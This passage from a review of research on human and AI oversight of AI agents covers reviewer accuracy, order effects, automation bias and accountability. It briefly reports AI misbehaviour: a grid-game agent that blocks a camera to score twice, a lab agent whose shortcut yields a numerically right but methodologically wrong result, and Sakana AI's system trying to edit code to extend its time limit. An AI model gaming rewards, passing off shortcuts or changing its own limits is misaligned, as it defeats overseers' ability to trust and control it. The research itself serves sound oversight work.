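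The forecasts don't have to be perfect. In a small grid game, an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 points per move. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, so an agent that blocked the camera could score twice. With accurate approval, the MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. With less accurate approval, it had to learn from rewards several moves ahead to finish the task. It could still do this without cheating, but the further ahead the rewards were, the more likely it was to block the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the basic result and then used approval scores that a model had learned from data. In short pilot runs, the agent never cheated but became much less capable.

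Developers also have to decide what counts as one step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps as large as the overseer can judge accurately, but small enough that no single step could do unacceptable harm. In the shop, an overseer could treat checking the copy and deleting the old records as a single step, so that approving it includes approving their order.

### AI reviewers and correct work

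An AI reviewer can read every step of a long plan without getting tired, which removes one reason for splitting the review, but AI reviewers also make errors.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how five AI models reviewed another assistant's recommendations. In each of 19 tasks, a user asked for a restaurant that met several requirements, such as good food, good service and a low price. The reviewer saw the candidates, some customer reviews and the recommendation. The recommended restaurant either met every requirement or failed exactly one. In the second case, at least one of the customer reviews showed the problem. The researchers varied how fully the assistant described its checking and whether each customer review was labelled with its restaurant's name. They analysed 4,551 verdicts.

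These are the average results of the five models when the reviews had no labels:

| Assistant's account of its work | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 60 |
| Four-step summary | 99% | 50% | 49 |
| Walkthrough of every requirement | 100% | 60% | 40 |
| Walkthrough and a claim to have rechecked one requirement | 100% | 60% | 40 |

When a recommendation was wrong, the claim to have rechecked was false, because it concerned the requirement that the restaurant failed to meet. The claim fooled almost none of the reviewers. Longer accounts led them to reject many more correct recommendations and catch almost no additional wrong ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models became stricter without getting worse at telling right from wrong. They measure this ability with d′, which treats a rise in the catch rate from 99% to 100%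 as a large gain. By the simpler measure in the table, that ability fell by 20 points. If 10 recommendations in 1,000 were wrong, the reviewers would reject about 390 correct ones with no account and about 590 with the walkthrough.

The models varied widely around this average. The false rejection rate of Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model from Alibaba, rose from 58% with no account to 96% with the fullest one. The rate rose by about 20 points for two other open models. It rose by 8 and 11 points for two Claude models, and those increases could be chance. The researchers cannot tell what made the Claude models steadier, because the five models differ in many ways.

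Qwen, the worst reviewer, had an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one, so rechecking only its low-confidence verdicts would find few of its errors. Confidence was more useful in three of the other models, where it was about 7 to 16 points lower for wrong rejections.

In about 60% of wrong rejections, the reviewer's stated reason was that it could not tell which restaurant a customer review described. Labeling the customer reviews eliminated this reason and reduced Qwen's false rejection rate with the fullest account from 96% to 65%. Even with labels, the three open models rejected more correct work as the accounts got longer, often on the grounds that no customer review confirmed that some requirement was met.

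*More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) similarly found that AI reviewers rejected both sound and faulty work more often when given longer stretches of a plan.

People seem to react to longer explanations differently from AI reviewers. Palod and colleagues' participants accepted more right answers when they saw a model's full reasoning, but they didn't accept fewer wrong ones. The comparison is loose because nobody has given people the restaurant tasks, though it suggests that a record written to persuade a human reviewer could make an AI reviewer more suspicious. Every wrong recommendation in Chen and colleagues' tasks had a visible flaw, so the tasks don't show whether a polished account can hide a hard-to-find fault.

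### Judging an action before and after seeing what followed

An AI judge may score the same action differently when it is also shown what happened next. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with JEV, a commercial model that answers questions with scores or choices instead of free text. JEV scored how far each action had helped to achieve the goal in 167 recorded runs of simulated household tasks (2,849 actions in total), and the researchers ranked the actions within each run by score. Showing JEV the immediate response to an action, as well as the run up to that point, moved actions by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking. Showing it the whole run moved them by 3.30 places.

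In one run, the agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. It put the mug away cold, took it out, heated it and put it back.

| Action | Score from the run so far | With the immediate response | With the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Take the mug out again | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Go to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
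| Heat the mug | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

As in the shop's plan, the agent took a step before another that should have come first. Without the later steps, JEV gave this mistake the highest score of the five. Scoring with the full run only partly corrected this, since putting the cold mug away still scored higher than going to the microwave. An AI reviewer that must approve actions before they happen never has the later steps, so it can only use the least reliable of these scores.

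Separate evidence suggests that the later scores were better, which a change in ranking alone would not show. The researchers used JEV's scores to train a small model on the household tasks. The model completed 72.8% of the tasks after training on final results alone, and 82.9% after training that also used the scores JEV gave each action after seeing the whole run. JEV completed only 42.9% when it chose the actions itself, so a model can judge actions usefully without being good at the task.

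The wording of the question also mattered. When JEV judged whether the task would succeed, instead of whether an action had helped, the trained model completed only 69.3% of the tasks. The outcome is the same for every action in a run, so JEV gave similar scores to actions that achieved part of the goal (0.63) and actions that changed nothing (0.58). When it judged whether each action had helped, the scores were 0.66 and 0.30. An AI reviewer asked whether the shop's move will go well might likewise give the deletion and the email similar scores.

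These results seem to contradict the advice behind MONA to keep outcomes out of the approval, probably because the tasks differ. The simulation can reliably check whether a hot mug is in the cabinet, so later steps are good evidence about earlier ones. In the loan experiment, a trick could produce a good result, and approval based on results rewarded the trick.

### Earlier verdicts in the same batch

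Developers often give an AI judge many items at once to save money, and its verdict on one item can then depend on its earlier verdicts. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, had three models accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 batches, each in a different random order. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, accepted 73.0% of proposals straight after a rejection and 66.6% straight after an acceptance.

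A judge with no memory would also show a small gap like this. Each accepted proposal leaves fewer good ones in the batch, so the next is slightly more likely to be weak. With 30 proposals, this could account for a gap of up to about 3 points, or roughly half of what Li and Ding observed. But when they controlled for the quality of each proposal, an acceptance still made the next acceptance less likely for all three judges. For GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, up to three previous verdicts influenced the next one. The judges were also stricter in some batches than in others, even though the batches contained the same proposals.

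The usual remedy is to shuffle the items many times and average the verdicts. Li and Ding show that this is a sound way to find the best single item. But it can misestimate how much better one group of items is than another, and collecting more verdicts does not remove the error. An agent's steps usually can't be shuffled, since their order is part of the plan. A reviewer could instead submit each step in a separate request with the full plan attached, so no verdict follows another, but this costs more.

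### People who know that the AI is usually right

Many reviewers will see an AI's opinion while they work and have good reason to trust it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *Confirmation bias* by telling people that an AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, and give more weight to, evidence that supports what one already believes.

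In their first study, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They answered each question alone, discussed it with an AI model, then answered again. The model's answer was right for three of each person's four questions. People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after the conversation, still below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's answer.

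Half of them also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. This did not reliably raise their accuracy overall, but they did better on the questions the model got wrong. Some people found errors by questioning the model until it contradicted itself, which would not work against a model that was wrong but consistent.

The second study gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each one, they read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. Another ten people, who researched the questions without any AI, also averaged 73%. Experts thought only about 40% of GPT-4's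 suggestions were likely to help.

People became more confident in the AI's answer after researching it, even when the answer was wrong. The same happened in a later group who earned $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims, even if the claim did not settle the question.

The researchers cannot be certain that confirmation bias was the cause, because the questions were hard and online sources can mislead even people who start with no opinion. A stronger test would give one group the right answer and another the wrong one before both researched the same question, then measure whether each group grew more confident in the answer it was given. The study does show that people who spent 20 minutes checking the AI's answers were no more accurate than the AI.

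Other research has found the same limit. Shi and colleagues cite an OpenAI experiment in which an AI critic improved people's performance, but the two together did no better than the AI alone. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. A human check on an AI reviewer therefore adds accuracy only if the person knows or notices something that the AI misses.

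### Judging before seeing the AI's advice

Reviewers could protect themselves from the AI's influence by reaching their own verdict first. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated criminal cases in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. In their first experiment, 150 people read witness statements that pointed clearly towards guilt or innocence, and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. They also saw a rating that supposedly came from an AI, which they could confirm or change. Half gave their own rating before seeing the AI's, and half afterwards. The AI agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

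| Right in the case where the AI was wrong | Own rating first | AI's rating first |
|---|---|---|
| When giving their own rating | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| When confirming or changing the AI's rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |

People who judged first did much better, but they lost most of this advantage when they saw the AI's rating. The remaining 9-point gap could easily be chance. Few people in either group accepted the wrong rating outright (25 of 150). Most of those who got the case wrong chose "medium" (43% of the people who had judged first and 46% of the others). The AI's error often made people give up a correct judgement for this vaguer one.

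Seeing the AI's rating first helped people when the rating was right. In the two cases where the AI agreed with the witnesses, 63% of the people who saw its rating first judged both correctly, compared with 35% of those who judged first. This benefit did not reliably appear in the second experiment, which had 260 people, nine cases and a scale from 0 to 100.

Wrong ratings again did harm. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who had not yet seen the AI's rating put the probability of guilt at 18 on average, compared with 28 for those who had seen it. Once everyone had seen the wrong ratings, the two groups did about equally badly. Only 31% of those who had judged first and 30% of the others were right in all three cases where the AI was wrong.

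Earlier experiments that Agudo and colleagues cite gave more support to judging first. In one, by Buçinca and colleagues, people chose healthier replacements for ingredients in a meal. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, those who decided before seeing it made better final choices than those who saw it at the start, although it still misled some of them. So judging first can help, but people may abandon their judgment when the AI disagrees.

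Agudo and colleagues therefore suggest that the person decide first, the AI give a second opinion, and somebody else settle any disagreement. They did not test this arrangement. For a plan like the shop's, the owner would write down any objection to the early deletion before opening the AI's review, and a third person would see both. The objection would stay on record even if the owner later dropped it.

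## What expertise and accountability change

Reviewing an agent's plan, or settling a disagreement about it, requires seeing what is wrong with a step and combining all the steps into one verdict that doesn't depend on the order in which they were read. Someone who knows the work well may be good at one of these and not the other. Bonner (1990), writing about auditors, divides a judgement into choosing which facts to look at, measuring what each one shows, and weighting and combining them. Knowledge of the task may help with some of these parts and not with others.

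Experts seem to be better at finding faults. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, experts working on the original faulty programs repaired nearly twice as many as non-experts. Researchers agree much less about whether experts are better at combining evidence. They have mostly studied this with auditors and air-defence officers, so the results apply to AI plans only by analogy.

### Auditors who read the same evidence in a different order

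Auditors have to turn many pieces of evidence into one opinion, and the order of the evidence can influence even experienced auditors. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* reports four experiments with 251 experienced auditors. Order made no significant difference in the two experiments without mixed evidence. In the other two, auditors saw two or four items that pointed in different directions. Order influenced those who answered after every item in both experiments, and those who answered once at the end in one of them.

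Expertise may still reduce the recency effect, the tendency to give later evidence more weight. Messier and Tubbs (1994), in *Recency effects in belief revision*, found that more experienced auditors showed less recency in their own judgements. But *Order effects and the extent of substantive testing* reports a recency effect that was no smaller among more experienced auditors. In that study, 57 auditors judged whether a company's internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors and fraud, would stop serious mistakes. They read two favourable and two unfavourable pieces of evidence and revised their opinion after each. Some read the favourable pieces first and others the unfavourable ones.

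The kind of experience may explain some of the disagreement. Arnold, Collier and colleagues (2000), in *The effect of experience and complexity on order and recency bias*, point out that in the belief-adjustment model, a task's complexity depends both on how familiar it is and on how much information it contains. Experience makes a task more familiar, but it doesn't reduce the amount of information. A database specialist may well take in the shop's five steps at once, but when reading a trace of several hundred actions, they probably have to form an opinion along the way, like anyone else.

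Temperament may matter as well as experience. *Professional skepticism and auditor judgment* reports two experiments that measured how sceptical experienced auditors were by temperament. When evidence arrived one piece at a time, auditors who scored higher on the parts of scepticism that concern examining evidence overweighted the latest piece less. The comparison is between people with different temperaments, so it doesn't show that telling reviewers to be sceptical would have the same effect.

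Organisations often rely on a senior person to correct a junior one. Messier and Tubbs also examined auditors who reviewed a subordinate's judgement that already contained a recency effect. They expected the reviewer's experience to matter here too, but found only weak support for this. In the shop, an owner who reads an employee's opinion of the agent's run may inherit the employee's bias towards the last few actions, so reading the plan itself would be safer.

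### Air-defence officers and the latest fact

The order in which experts receive information can also change how they interpret it. In *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence*, Adelman and Bresnick (1995) tested Patriot air-defence missile officers on US Army simulators. Under some conditions, officers who received the same information in a different order identified aircraft differently and made different decisions about whether to engage them.

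Adelman, in *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, attributes this to whether the officers could explain away the most recent fact. If they could, they kept their earlier impression, which is a primacy effect. Otherwise, they went with the latest fact. Suppose an aircraft answers a friendly identification signal and then leaves its approved route. An officer might conclude that a friendly pilot is avoiding a storm. If the aircraft leaves its route first, the officer has no reason yet to think the pilot is friendly, so the detour may look like the start of an attack.

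The belief-adjustment model cannot represent explaining away if it gives every fact a fixed strength. Similarly, evidence seemed stronger to those of Qiao and Lagnado's mock jurors who had just read the other side. People could explain away a step in the shop's plan in the same way. The line "delete the old records" would alarm most people on its own, but it sounds like tidying up after "copy the customer records to the new system". Specialists can think of more innocent reasons for an odd step than beginners can, so they might be quicker to excuse it, though this is speculation.

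Adelman found the pattern in two-person teams as well as individuals. A second reviewer who reads the same steps in the same order may therefore excuse the same step for the same reason. Adelman and Bresnick planned to study whether a different display could remove the bias.

### Having to justify a verdict

Accountability, in this research, means having to justify one's judgements to other people. In *Debiasing Audit Judgment with Accountability* (1993), Kennedy tested whether it removes two kinds of error, recency and the curse of knowledge. In the curse of knowledge, people cannot set aside what they know when they judge how things would look without it.

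Accountability eliminated recency among MBA students. Professional auditors showed no recency even without accountability. The curse of knowledge persisted in both groups, whether or not people had to justify themselves.

Kennedy had predicted this difference. People make some errors because they are saving effort, and expecting to explain a judgement gives them a reason to try harder. Other errors come from what people know, remember or have in front of them, and trying harder doesn't change that. A reviewer who knows that deletions are permanent but skims the plan might catch the early deletion if the owner will ask for reasons. A reviewer who doesn't know that the agent's "check" needs the old records for comparison will miss the problem however carefully they write up their approval. Outcome bias looks more like the curse of knowledge than a lack of effort, because the reviewer has to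 ignore a result they already know. If so, accountability may do little for people who review a run after learning how it ended.

Kennedy suspected that the professionals showed no recency because they were used to justifying themselves at work. That can't be the full explanation, because many of the auditors in the other experiments, who were from the same profession, did show recency.

Justification also doesn't reliably make people more accurate. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) taught people to estimate a quantity from several cues and required them to justify their judgements in randomly chosen trials. People had to multiply the cues in one experiment and add them in the other. Having to justify their judgements changed neither their accuracy nor the way they combined the cues, but it made them less confident. This result is compatible with the earlier one if justification mainly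 prevents careless errors, since Hoffmann and colleagues were not testing for recency.

An easier remedy is to have reviewers go back over their own work. Ayuananda's *Belief revision* lists attempts to reduce order effects in auditing, including Trotman and Wright's 1996 work on audit experience and a self-review method that Ashton and Kennedy proposed in 2002. With self-review, staff auditors judging whether a company could stay in business no longer showed recency. Similarly, someone reviewing an agent's plan could reread all the steps together before giving a final verdict, which takes little effort when there are five.

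### Teachers who let a wrong grade stand

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether experts correct a single error in plain view, whereas the experiments with auditors and officers concern how experts combine evidence. They sent each of 1,339 Greek schoolteachers one piece of student work in the teacher's own subject, with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. A list beside the work marked each of its five answers as correct or incorrect. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair grade was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. Others saw one correct answer, so the fair grade was 2 and the suggestion was too generous. The researchers also varied whether the suggestion was attributed to a colleague or an algorithm.

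Each teacher then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair grade. A teacher who left the grade at 5 was off by three points.

| Suggested grade of 5 | Fair grade | Average distance, "colleague" | Average distance, "algorithm" | Difference after adjustment (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too generous | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

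When a suggested grade was too harsh, teachers stayed further from the fair grade if they thought the suggestion came from an algorithm. Goulas and colleagues report that this made the gap from the fair grade 22% larger, based on a statistical model that allows for differences between teachers and counties. The raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. When the suggested grade was too generous, thinking it came from an algorithm made no reliable difference.

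The label accounts for about a tenth of the three-point error, less than the headline suggests. On average, teachers in every group removed only roughly half of the error when the suggested grade was too harsh and less than half when it was too generous, even when they thought a colleague had made the mistake. These shares are rough because the averages include any grades that teachers moved too far or in the wrong direction. Every group saw a suggested grade, so the experiment doesn't show how much the suggestion itself held teachers back. Some may have seen that the work deserved a 2 but not wanted to give it. Several of the teachers' comments were about illness, learning difficulties and hard family circumstances.

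These experts therefore probably didn't miss the errors, since the list made them easy to see. Goulas and colleagues say that the design isolates reluctance to overrule a source, not the ability to find a fault. This suggests that reviewers of AI plans can notice a problem and still not fully act on it.

It is less clear why the label mattered. The researchers asked teachers how able, fair and responsible the source seemed, and attribute about 73% of the label's effect on harsh grades to perceived ability and about 47% to perceived responsibility. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so they must overlap. The researchers explain the role of ability by saying that the algorithm looked more competent than a colleague, but they also report that teachers rated the algorithm's ability lower in both situations. Teachers gave these ratings after the grade, so they may also have been justifying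 what they had just done.

Years of teaching made no significant difference to the effect. The effect was clear among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, those in the humanities and those who rated their technological skills highly, and small or absent among the others. Technically confident teachers were evidently no better as reviewers, but some of the estimates for different groups overlap, so the results don't establish that they were worse.

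A harsh grade is like an AI reviewer's rejection of a sound plan. The AI models in Chen and colleagues' restaurant experiment wrongly rejected many correct recommendations, and a person reluctant to overrule a strict AI would leave many such rejections in place. A generous grade is more like an AI reviewer's approval of a faulty plan, and in that case the teachers' results give no reason to blame the AI label. The comparison is loose because each teacher judged one exercise with the answers already marked, and no part of it depended on an earlier part.

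### What reviewers needed in a fly laboratory

In real work, nobody supplies the list of correct and incorrect answers. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) spent time with a computational biology team that tests whether coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, can do ordinary laboratory tasks in a way that scientists would accept. The team runs the agents under fixed conditions and examines the results and records afterwards, rather than watching the agents continuously.

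One task used videos of fruit flies near a small light. The agent had to compare how fast the flies moved when the light was on and when it was off. It should have calculated averages for each fly and then averaged across the flies. Instead, it used one fly with plenty of data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the result fell within the accepted margin, and the scientists at first believed the agent had succeeded. They found the shortcut only when they checked its steps. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

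Suppose four flies speed up by 1, 4, 5 and 10 millimetres per second when the light comes on. The average is 5, and an agent that copies the third fly's figure four times also gets 5. If it had copied the first or last fly's figure instead, it would have reported 1 or 10. The copied figures would also wrongly suggest that all flies react alike. A person can catch this only if they know that flies differ and can see what the agent did with the data.

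Another task was to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as standing or swinging. The agent had to turn positions into speeds, smooth the speeds, apply a cut-off, and keep only the periods when the fly was walking. Ryo checked the work with a simple plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the two lines don't alternate, something has gone wrong. Ryo's expertise let him review a long sequence without reading every step, because most serious mistakes in the early steps would disrupt this pattern.

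The same plot would not reveal a smaller fault. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that passes data between them can shift every label by one video frame. If walking starts at frame 100 in a MATLAB file, Python will read that as the 101st frame unless the agent corrects for it. Both programs would still run without errors, and the legs would still alternate. Like the fault in the shop's plan, this one lies between two steps that are each fine on their own. To find it, a reviewer has to know that the two languages count differently and be able to see where the data passed from one to the other.

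Passi and Singh argue that reviewers need to know enough about the system, see enough of its actions and have meaningful control over it before they can step in usefully. They think builders tend to add pause buttons and approval prompts because these are easier to make than a usable account of what the agent did. A limit also provides little control if the agent can change it. When Sakana AI tested a system for automating research in 2024, experiments ran past their time limit, and the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

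The laboratory also had to decide how much of the method to write into the instructions. Telling the agent to compute each fly's average first would guard against the single-fly shortcut. But a scientist can forbid only the mistakes they foresee, and the team worried that very detailed instructions would replace the agent's own scientific thinking and make the test meaningless. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions, while detailed ones cost more to run. An ordinary user isn't testing the agent, so they have no reason to withhold detail.

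Time limits how much reviewers can check. Passi and Singh describe a team of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to work out which birthplaces of American presidents lie farthest apart. The answer was two city names, but the log ran to 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. A person watching live has to absorb the same material while the plan is still changing, and has to act before the damage is done. Passi and Singh argue this from how the systems work and did not measure how reviewers perform under pressure. Experiments on order effects have left a similar gap, and Pietsch and Messier (2017) called for research on how time pressure combines with experience and task complexity in the belief-adjustment model.

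Holding people accountable can be unfair when they were in no position to prevent the failure. Passi and Singh borrow the term "moral crumple zones" for people blamed in this way. Kennedy's students could improve by putting in more effort, but an employee who has to sign off an agent's work without the time to read the record or the power to stop the run cannot. Passi and Singh therefore want organisations to say who may halt an agent or demand a rerun, and to count the review as part of that person's job.

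### Whether training in AI is enough

The evidence that understanding AI better, or having more experience with it, makes people better reviewers is weak. In the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment, people who rated themselves as more experienced with automatic assistants trusted the agent more and were slightly worse at judging its results. The technically confident teachers did no better than the others.

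Short training can also make people suspicious of good and bad advice alike. *The harsh verdict gets a pass* (2026), a training module about the teacher experiment, cites a trial by Puppart and Aru in which a brief lesson in AI literacy did not significantly reduce students' over-reliance on AI, and students ignored correct advice more often afterwards. Suppose students reject 50% of wrong advice and 5% of right advice before a lesson, and 50% and 15% afterwards. The gap between the two rates, which measures how well they tell wrong advice from right, falls from 45 percentage points to 35, although they may well feel more careful.

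In three experiments set in a medical context, Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that people adopted an AI's biases less when they were warned about its biases and errors. The training module also cites work by Beck and colleagues in which people sceptical of AI caught more of its errors, though sceptics may also reject more of its sound work.

Training seems most promising when it teaches a check that fits the task and shows people whether the check worked. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed more hidden defects after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed, and Ryo's plot worked because it relied on a fact about flies. Knowing in general that language models make things up would not have exposed the single fly or the shifted frame. Someone who reviews plans like the shop's could learn to ask which steps cannot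 be undone and what must be true before each of those steps runs.

It is unknown whether that would work. None of these experiments showed experts and beginners the same multi-step AI plan in both a safe and a dangerous order, and none tested whether having to justify an approval helps people notice the difference. Such a test would need sound plans as well as faulty ones, because a reviewer who has learned to distrust every deletion would reject the safe order too.
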